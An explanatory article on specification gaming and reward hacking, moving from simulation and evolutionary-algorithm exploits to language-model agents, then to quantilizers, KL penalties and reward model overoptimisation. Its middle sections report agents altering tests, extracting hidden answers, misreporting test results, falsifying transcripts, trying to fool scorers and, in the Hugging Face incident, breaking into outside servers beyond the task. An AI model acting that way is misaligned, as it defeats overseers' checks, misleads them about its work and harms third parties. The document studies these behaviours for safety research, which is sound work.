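Stopping a car on the ramp can raise the average speed. For example, if nineteen cars are on the highway and a twentieth merges from the ramp, slowing everyone to 90 km/h, the average speed is 90 km/h. If the twentieth car stops on the ramp and the others continue at 100 km/h, the average is 95 km/h. But the people in the stopped car never arrive, so the average commute becomes much longer.

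Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp to help traffic on the highway. The simulated drivers would not do it either, because their model has each car go as fast as it can and slow down when it gets too close to the car in front. Average speed had looked like a sensible proxy when judged by the simulated drivers' behaviour, which did not include this strategy.

This may also explain why two measurements appear to conflict. Pan and colleagues found that most of their proxies correlated well with the true reward, and that agents gamed some of them anyway. The exception was average speed in the merging task, which correlated negatively with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation for the same proxy. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over whole runs by agents trained on the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues measured it over single moments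 of driving by a policy based on a model of human drivers.

Some of the other failures are open to dispute. In the epidemic simulation, larger agents tightened social distancing rules earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average severity of the rules low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions before any visible outbreak may cause public unrest, but a health official might call it good policy. In the insulin simulation, larger agents gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk further. The extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, even though Pan and colleagues priced a visit at about 4,200 units of insulin. The agents were gaming the proxy only if the true reward is to minimise the patient's bill.

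Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. In the traffic simulation, agents with finer control over acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. More testing for infections, which gave the epidemic agents better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

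Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by their distance from a trusted policy, which came from a small agent and had acceptable true reward. Their detectors compared the two policies' action probabilities in the situations that the suspect agent reached. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random bad policy above a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. In the merging task with average speed as the proxy, two detectors that averaged the distance over time scored 53% and 55%. A third, which used the spread of the distances, scored 71%, but only 57% when the proxy's flaw was that it measured speed only near the merge. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, so none was reliable, though the percentages are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

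### Simulator faults, faulty judges and legal moves

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. In several, the simulator was at fault. One program, meant to bring aircraft to a gentle stop on a carrier deck, learned to apply a braking force so large that the number overflowed. The simulator sometimes recorded this force as zero, which earned a perfect score. Pan and colleagues found a similar bug in Riverraid, which some agents used to hold their plane still at the start of a level while the game went on. Records of real pilots cannot contain such strategies, because real aircraft don't have these bugs.

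Records of people using the same software may include some of the exploits an algorithm finds and miss others. In the game Q*bert, an evolutionary algorithm found two exploits. One, luring an enemy off the edge without losing a life, relied on a bug that people already knew about. The other made the platforms blink and points pour in after the first level, and raised the best score by any algorithm from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of this second bug, even after decades of play.

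In other cases the simulation worked correctly but the measurement or judgement was wrong. Examples are Eurisko's creator slots, the video of the robot hand and the frozen Atari rewards. Another, from Lehman and colleagues' collection, is a program scored on how closely its output matched a set of target files. It deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to it and every other candidate.

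The boat, the blocked ramp, the early restrictions and the costly insulin are different again, because nothing malfunctioned. The agent made a move that the rules allowed, and the proxy measured it correctly, but the designers had not considered that move when they chose the proxy. They had no bug to fix, so they could only change the reward or restrict the agent. Lehman and colleagues use "legitimate" more narrowly, for surprises that respect the experimenter's intent, such as a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows when the task was to keep its feet off the ground. The evolved radio is hard to classify because it failed as an oscillator, but its makers valued it as a device that had built its own sensor.

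### Selection in lists of anecdotes

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps a widely used list of specification gaming, which Laidlaw and colleagues cite for the claim that reward hacking is common. A list of cases can show that proxy gaming happens in many settings, but not how often, since it leaves out the training runs in which nothing odd occurred. Pan and colleagues also reported the proxies that caused no trouble, but they wrote all nine of their proxies to be flawed, so their failure rate of five in nine is weak evidence of how often proxies fail when designers try to get them right.

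The selection also affects how new the exploits appear. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories of surprise, and researchers are surprised by behaviour they have not seen before. Such a collection would rarely include an agent that rediscovered a cheat every player knew, so it probably over-represents strategies that had not been recorded before.

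## Documented cases in language models and software agents

A language model can also work as a software agent, which reads a task, runs commands on a computer and acts on the results. Developers test such agents on large sets of automatically scored tasks, so researchers can count how often they cheat. The models usually write out their reasoning as they work (their chain of thought), which often shows whether a model had recognised a shortcut as forbidden.

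Most of these counts measure task gaming, not the exploitation of a training reward. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can tell from a high rate that the model cheats, but not which training reward, if any, led to the cheating.

### Cheating on programming tasks

METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reviewed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and detected many cases of cheating. It also examined whether such reasoning is good evidence, and found that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated reader to detect that it had done so. Cheats simple enough to need no written reasoning could still escape detection.

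METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a later study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of the successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR treats this figure as a minimum. It covers only runs that looked successful, and so excludes agents that tried to cheat and failed.

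METR collected 44 incidents of overreach or deception, including one in which an agent made a fake screenshot. These came from companies' public and private reports as well as METR's own tests, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

METR (2026) had more trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that it tested before release. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

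A run counted as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Similarly, students are known to get hold of marking schemes, and programmers who know the tests sometimes write code that does little besides pass them.

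METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its usual method may underrate the model, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks, because the model had tried to cheat in every run. The highest figure estimates how long a task can be before the model fails to get a passing score even by cheating, so it measures proxy reward rather than ability. It is also extrapolated far beyond the test tasks, which take people a day at most. METR instead relied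 on the model's other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR gave no figure for the rate and noted that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text, though METR says their review changed none of its conclusions. In its own account of the model, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

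METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because if OpenAI could detect and report this cheating, it would probably have detected more dangerous tendencies too. By the same argument, a later model caught cheating much less often would not necessarily be more honest, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

### Right answers by the wrong method

Science tests usually check only the final answer, so they can reward cheating even when there are no hidden files to find. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts a correct solution as a hack if the model guesses, searches through numbers or extrapolates from a few cases at the step the problem was meant to test. An unusual method is not a hack if experts would accept it as a proper way to solve the problem.

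Ren and colleagues found hacks in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% of solutions to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by specialists. Hacks made up 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers that earned credit, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 answered more of the questions correctly than Kimi-K3, 48.1% to 46.9%, but Kimi-K3 leads by 41.7% to 38.0% if hacks earn no credit.

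These rates depend on an automated judge, a panel of language models in which no model judges its own solutions. To check the judge, 21 experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, and found that 35.2% were hacks. Ren and colleagues selected the sample to include many suspected hacks, so this percentage doesn't estimate how often hacks normally occur. The judge caught only 61% of the hacks the experts identified, so the paper describes all its rates as lower bounds.

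That conclusion is too strong. The judge flagged 32.4% of the solutions, but 61% of the hacks identified by the experts is only about 21.5% of the solutions. The experts had called the other 11% or so clean, so about a third of the judge's flags were wrong by their standard. If its error rates were the same elsewhere, false alarms would outnumber missed hacks wherever the true hacking rate was below about 30%. The judge flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so it is evidently more accurate on those, but the measured rates for harder problems could be too high or too low.

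Some of the labels are also debatable. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until their product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer. The model gamed the test only if the examiner wanted a particular method and not just the correct primes.

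In a clearer case, one model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before it proposed an answer and checked it. People taking exams do this too, and they also assume that a pattern seen in three cases will hold in general. The strategies in the study are familiar, although the models apply them to much harder problems than most people could.

Ren and colleagues also told models to avoid such shortcuts and to decline a problem if they had no valid derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strongest version of this instruction reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and models declined 27.3% of the problems. Correct answers that relied on a hack fell from 9.4% to 2.1%, but correct answers that the judge considered legitimate also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

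### Cheating after repeated failure

METR found the most cheating on hard problems, as did Ren and colleagues. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models (Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B) for a sign that a task was going badly and that cheating might follow.

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers had the models write stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly, with no cheating in any of them. They averaged the activations for each kind of story and took the difference, which gave a direction in the space of activations. A model's "task badness" at a given moment is how far its activations lie in this direction. In a simple check, task badness rose with the number of failed attempts mentioned in a sentence, up to about ten, but did not rise comparably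 with the number of seconds mentioned in the same sentence.

The researchers then gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests, so that no honest solution could pass. The models should have reported the problem, but they often altered the tests or wrote code that simply returned the expected answers, though their instructions discouraged it. Programmers under pressure are known to do both. The paper also draws on earlier research that found people were more likely to cheat when they were falling short of a goal.

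In Qwen, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations in the ten turns before the model first altered a test, compared with a rise of only 0.2 percentage points in runs without cheating. After the cheat it dropped to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks. No particular level predicted cheating, since 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run was more informative but still far from reliable as a warning, since it would rank a random cheating run above a random honest one 77% of the time.

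The researchers tested whether task badness causes cheating by changing Qwen's activations while it worked. On one task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced the rate to 39%. The model still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy but spent longer on honest attempts. On another task, adding the same amount raised the cheating rate from 41% to 87%.

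Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but did so by making the model misreport test results. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly said that the tests had passed, even directly after a message that they had failed. Even the moderate change was about ten times as large as the natural rise before a cheat, so the experiment shows that this direction can influence cheating, but not that the natural rise is large enough to cause it.

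The pattern also varied between models. Gemma's task badness rose before it altered tests, but not before it copied a competitor's work in a simulated business assignment, where the instructions were ambiguous about whether it could open the file. GPT-OSS had high task badness in both cheating runs and honest failures, so the measure did not distinguish them. In one GPT-OSS run that did fit the pattern well, the model failed 23 times at a programming problem, then reasoned that it could not solve it and might cheat by calling a forbidden function that returned the answer.

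### The Hugging Face incident

Apparently impossible tasks also contributed to a far more serious case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, as a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve an answer called a flag. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

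OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and passed them on. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, gaining control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtaining limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day.

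The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether an agent had used the intended weakness. Agents then tried to make a false solution look genuine or to interfere with the scoring. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

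This makes the incident hard to fit into definitions that compare scores. Producing the flag without solving the task would have gamed the proxy. The attack was an attempt to satisfy a stricter scorer that did not exist, and it greatly lowered the true reward without affecting the proxy.

Published accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. Fortune (2026), drawing on a report by Hugging Face, said they were searching for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI also calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from records of other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face. Many agents were already very confident that their own tasks were impossible, in which case there was no genuine solution to steal. OpenAI's account partly supports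 this conclusion, since it reports that in many cases agents continued the attack days after finding the correct flag. A search for answers may explain why some agents first looked at Hugging Face, but interest in the scorer better explains why they persisted.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their investigation had important limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but these were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also had no access to the internal model that was mainly responsible.

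Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all in small tests. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This technical disagreement matters to anyone who relies on logs to detect cheating. Both found that the agents intended to deceive the automated scorer, and both found little or no sign that the agents tried to deceive people.

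OpenAI also found proxy gaming in the stricter sense, where training rewards the unwanted behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Cheating of this kind became more common over the training runs that contributed to the model behind the attack. OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test. It also notes that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, so it is difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training.

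People had already done much of what the agents did. Criminals use leaked passwords and divide up the work of an attack, and OpenAI compares the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by human groups. It also calls this the first known case of an automated group of agents acting offensively without authorisation. The agents found some security flaws that nobody had reported, so those exploits were new even if the general approach was not. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help others, which someone taking an ordinary exam has little reason to do.

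Some agents read about the attack, described it as unethical and declined to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the message system for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined, often acknowledging in their reasoning that the activity was outside the task. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its public products could reduce such intrusions more than a hundredfold, so the rate in this test is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

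### Loopholes in simulated regulations

The agents in the Hugging Face incident broke rules they had recognised. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied strategies that follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. They built 72 simulated regulatory systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real rules with loopholes that people had found and authorities had later closed, and removed the corrections. Another 20 contained invented loopholes, and the last 20 placed those same loopholes in fictional worlds.

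For each system, researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning. The model read the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote a plan, with no instruction to look for loopholes. A second language model simulated the outcome and scored the plan. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it. Later plans that broke the new rule received no reward, so the model had to find another way to score highly.

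In the 32 historical systems, the trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that authorities had closed. The best alternative without training found 53.75% with the same number of attempts, so much of the result came from what the model could already produce. Its pretraining data may have included some of the real cases, and removing the corrections from the rules would not remove what it had learned about them. The trained model tended to find loopholes in the order in which authorities had closed them. It also found some that were still open but that proposed reforms would close.

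People had used the loopholes behind those matches, so the strategies were not new. Another 12.8% of distinct plans in the historical systems matched no known correction, as did 34.2% in the systems with invented loopholes and 32.6% in the fictional worlds. These percentages are the closest thing to a measured rate of new exploits in language models, but they do not show how many plans were new to people. Someone may have used a real loophole that the authorities never closed. In the invented systems, a plan without a match exploited something other than the loophole the designers had planted.

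The plans without a match may also include some that would not work. A language model rated the feasibility of the trained model's plans from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.8 for the historical systems, 2.2 for those with invented loopholes and 1.9 for the fictional worlds. The matching was more reliable, since the automated judge agreed with people on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and corrections.

Each added rule closed a loophole that the model had already used, but further training led to subtler ones. Penalties during training slowed this process but did not stop it. Safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests also had little effect, because the task was only to produce a plan with a high score.

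## The view that an agent should stay close to observed behaviour

In Liu and colleagues' simulated regulations, each added rule closed one loophole and the model found another. A designer can try to avoid this cycle by keeping the agent close to a population's recorded behaviour. The designer then doesn't have to list the strategies to forbid, because the agent may do only what the population already does, in roughly the same proportions.

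The case for this view is mostly arithmetic. Suppose people in some job cause a serious accident once in a million decisions. If an agent faces the same decisions and never takes any action more than ten times as often as they do, it will cause such an accident at most once in 100,000 decisions. The designers don't need to know what the accidents are, which actions lead to them or how to measure the damage. They need a population that causes few disasters and a limit on how much more often the agent may take each action. Since ten times zero is zero, the limit also excludes every unobserved strategy, including those nobody has imagined.

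An agent under such a limit can still do better than the population by choosing the population's best actions more often, though it gives up any better strategy that nobody has tried.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this argument into an algorithm, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. The quantilizer needs a base distribution β, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The designer chooses a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent ranks all actions by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, with chances proportional to their base probabilities.

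With q = 0.1, the agent picks from the top tenth of what people do. With q = 1, it only imitates, and as q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action the base distribution includes.

Each action that the agent keeps has its base probability divided by q, except that an action on the boundary may get less. So the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is never more than β(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds its true reward. If c(a) is never negative, then

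Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ β(a) · c(a)

and the agent's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times as costly as the people it draws on, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The inequality holds for every possible hidden cost, so nobody has to know what the proxy leaves out.

*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, gives the example of a system built to cure cancer. The system might lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, and an imperfect proxy might score this highly. People would almost never do this, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to do it either. The announcement also compares quantilizers with agents that only look for a good enough result. Such an agent might build a second agent that maximises the proxy, since this is an effective way to get such a result, but a quantilizer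 will rarely do so if people rarely would.

In the three-strategy example, let the base distribution be the imitator, which uses A with probability 0.6, B with 0.399 and C with 0.001.

| q | Chance of C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 5.40 | 5.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.25% | 6.01 | 5.96 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 6.04 | 5.84 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 6.40 | 4.40 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10 | −10 |

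At q = 0.1 the quantilizer almost always picks B and does clearly better than the imitator. At q = 0.001 it always picks C. C has a hidden cost of 20, so the average hidden cost is 0.02 for the imitator, 0.2 for the quantilizer at q = 0.1, and 20 for the quantilizer at q = 0.001. The quantilizer's averages are exactly 10 and 1,000 times the imitator's, and the guarantee holds in both cases.

So the guarantee limits how many times worse than the base the agent can be, and the designers have to decide what multiple they can accept. Here any q above about 0.026 improves on the imitator, but the designers could not work out that threshold without knowing the true reward of C. If they could use the population's real behaviour as the base instead of the imitator, the agent would never pick C at any q, and would always pick B at any q up to 0.4.

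### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

If a strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, and all of the hidden cost lies in that action, then the strategy's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base's. To keep the guarantee whatever the hidden cost turns out to be, a strategy must therefore give each action a a probability of at most β(a)/q. The strategy that gets the most proxy reward within these limits gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1. This strategy is the quantilizer.

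A strategy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, because that action could do any amount of hidden harm without changing the average harm under the base distribution.

This proof assumes that the base's average hidden cost is small. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defends the assumption by comparing the designer to a teacher. A good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but then has to show it properly in the demonstrations. The proof also assumes that the proxy can overstate the true reward but not understate it by much. Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee if this second assumption changes:

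| What the proxy may miss | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harms of any size, benefits only up to a limit | A quantilizer |
| Benefits of any size, harms only up to a limit | Pure imitation or pure maximisation |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Pure imitation |

The second row follows because a quantilizer drops the low-scoring actions. All of the hidden benefit might lie in those actions, and each action it keeps might do the largest possible harm. In that case, the quantilizer risks as much as a maximiser but earns less proxy reward.

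The third row relates to the three-strategy example, in which the population uses A more often than B, although B scores higher. People may have a reason for this that the proxy leaves out. If A had a hidden benefit of 1,000 and B a hidden harm of 1,500, the two would cancel in the population's average, since 0.6 × 1,000 = 0.4 × 1,500. An agent that always picked B would lose 1,500 points. No compromise between imitation and maximisation is safe against this, because any change in the proportions could increase the harm and reduce the benefit.

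Whether a proxy can be assumed to miss harms but no enormous benefits depends on the task. Ordinary human actions may have large good and bad effects in the distant future that roughly cancel on average, and MIRI lists this as a case in which quantilizers do badly. The assumption is more plausible for a narrow task, such as answering a customer's question.

Repeated decisions cause a more practical difficulty. If an agent makes two decisions and quantilizes each one separately with q = 1/8, it may choose a particular pair of actions up to 64 times as often as the base distribution does. Quantilizing the pair as a single choice limits the factor to 8. In Taylor's extreme example, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a 50% probability. No single choice can become more than twice as likely. But over a million minutes, the sequence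 of purchases and sales could encode a computer program, and if another machine ran it, the damage could be of any size.

The factors multiply only if the harm comes from a combination of actions. If hidden harms add up from one decision to the next, a quantilizer that treats each decision separately still does at most 1/q times as much harm as the base. The assumption that harms add up is doubtful for language model agents, since a break-in can consist of commands that are each ordinary.

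### Is a quantilizer just a limited maximiser?

One critic has objected that a quantilizer is for practical purposes a maximiser that may only use strategies with short descriptions. Suppose that q = 1/1,024 and that strategies are drawn at random from the base distribution and put in a numbered list. About one in 1,024 will be in the top 1/1,024, from which the quantilizer chooses, so the first such strategy will probably have a number of around a thousand. Giving that number takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, plus a fixed amount to describe how to generate the list. A maximiser limited to descriptions of this length can therefore do as well as the quantilizer.

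The argument also works in reverse if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions. The best strategy that 10 bits can describe then makes up roughly 1/1,024 of the distribution, so a quantilizer with a similar q will find it. Researchers had already considered making a powerful AI safe by restricting its output and mostly rejected the idea, so the critic considers quantilizers a failure too.

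The reverse argument needs a base distribution that gives a fair share of probability to every short computer program. A distribution of human actions doesn't, since people rarely type out random programs and run them. When the base is human actions, only the first half of the argument holds. In that half, the maximiser chooses among samples of human behaviour, so it is limited in much the same way as the quantilizer. The objection is strongest when q is very small. With q = 0.1, the description budget is only about 3 bits, which leaves little room to search for an exploit.

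### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which a maximiser was known to game the proxy. In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills. The true reward is for reaching the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right, so a maximiser stays on the right-hand hill. In Hopper, a simulated robot should move forward without falling. The proxy is how far the robot leans forward, so a maximiser leans and falls over. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and a maximiser traps the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. Carey's true reward includes a penalty for this.

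People supplied 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Carey built a quantilizer by ranking these by proxy reward and training a network to copy the top fraction q. He compared quantilizers with values of q down to 0.01 against a network that copied all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximisers on all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but in two of the three it outperformed only the maximisers.

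The quantilizers did best in Hopper, which isn't what the theory would have predicted. Its guarantee applies to only one of the three tasks, Video Pinball, because the hidden reward there is never positive. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. The top 1% of the demonstrations amounts to about 38 in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and a network can't learn much from four games. Each quantilizer was also a trained approximation of the one in the theory, so it might sometimes do things that none of the selected demonstrations contained.

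Few researchers have followed this up with practical systems, and GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But best-of-n sampling, a common way of using language models, comes close to it. The model writes n responses, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A particular response can only be picked if the model wrote it at least once in n attempts, so its probability rises at most n-fold, which is the same guarantee that a quantilizer with q = 1/n gives.

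### The KL penalty in training from human feedback

Developers of language models more often keep a model close to a base policy with a penalty. In training from human feedback, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the model's reward combines the reward model's score with a penalty based on KL divergence. For a response y to a prompt x, one can write it as

R̃(x, y) − λ · ln( π(y|x) / β(y|x) )

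where π is the model in training, β is the base policy and λ is the weight of the penalty. On average over the model's responses, the second term is λ times the KL divergence.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a theorem about the policy that maximises this reward. The best policy multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

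π(y|x) = β(y|x) · e^(R̃(x, y)/λ) / Z

where Z does the rescaling. A response with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero whatever its score.

A quantilizer multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, however high the action's proxy score. Under a KL penalty, the increase depends on the score, so a response that the reward model greatly overrates can become far more likely, even if the KL divergence is small. For example, if a policy raises an action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales the others down slightly, the action becomes 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats.

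In the three-strategy example, with the imitator as the base policy, the results are:

| λ | Chance of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% | 5.41 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.37 |
| 1 | 8.1% | 4.38 |
| 0.5 | 86% | −7.80 |

No value of λ raises the average above about 5.41, which is barely better than the imitator's 5.38. The quantilizer that picks C 1% of the time averages 5.84. The KL penalty does worse because the proxy gives C four points more than B, but gives B only one point more than A. A λ low enough to move most of the probability from A to B also makes C far too likely.

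### How reward models fail under optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model moves away from its base policy. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold reward.

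The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They found that the gold score followed simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning respectively, the curves are

R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d)

where α and β are now constants that depend on the reward model. (The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.) Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score returns to its starting level at twice the distance of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. On the reinforcement learning curve it does so at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

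Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats from the initial policy. The formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats from the initial policy. Larger reward models trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance.

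The language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than the one with 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result differs from Pan and colleagues' traffic and epidemic simulations, where larger agents often found worse exploits.

These curves support part of the case for staying close. The gold score rose before it fell, so an agent that stopped near the peak would have done better than the base policy. The curves give less support to the KL penalty as a method. When Gao and colleagues varied its weight, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It also produced a higher proxy score at a given distance with no matching gain in gold score, and the researchers left it out of all their other reinforcement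 learning experiments. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the details of training.

KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement or the same overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. Setting a fixed limit on KL divergence therefore doesn't provide a fixed margin of safety.

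The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and the reinforcement learning curve fitted these too. The experiments used a language model's verdicts as the true measure. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in everyday training runs, where the training reward keeps climbing but other evaluations peak and then decline. Models learn to write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, or to repeat rare fragments of text that the reward model overrates.

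### Whether recent training keeps the penalty

Training recipes published in 2026 differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, keeps it at a weight of 0.1 to prevent overoptimisation. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalysts, keeps it partly to prevent "exploitative outputs". *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model on science and mathematics problems, drops it because two graphics processors did not have enough memory for both the model and its base policy. All three are small projects, so they are weak evidence about what the largest developers do.

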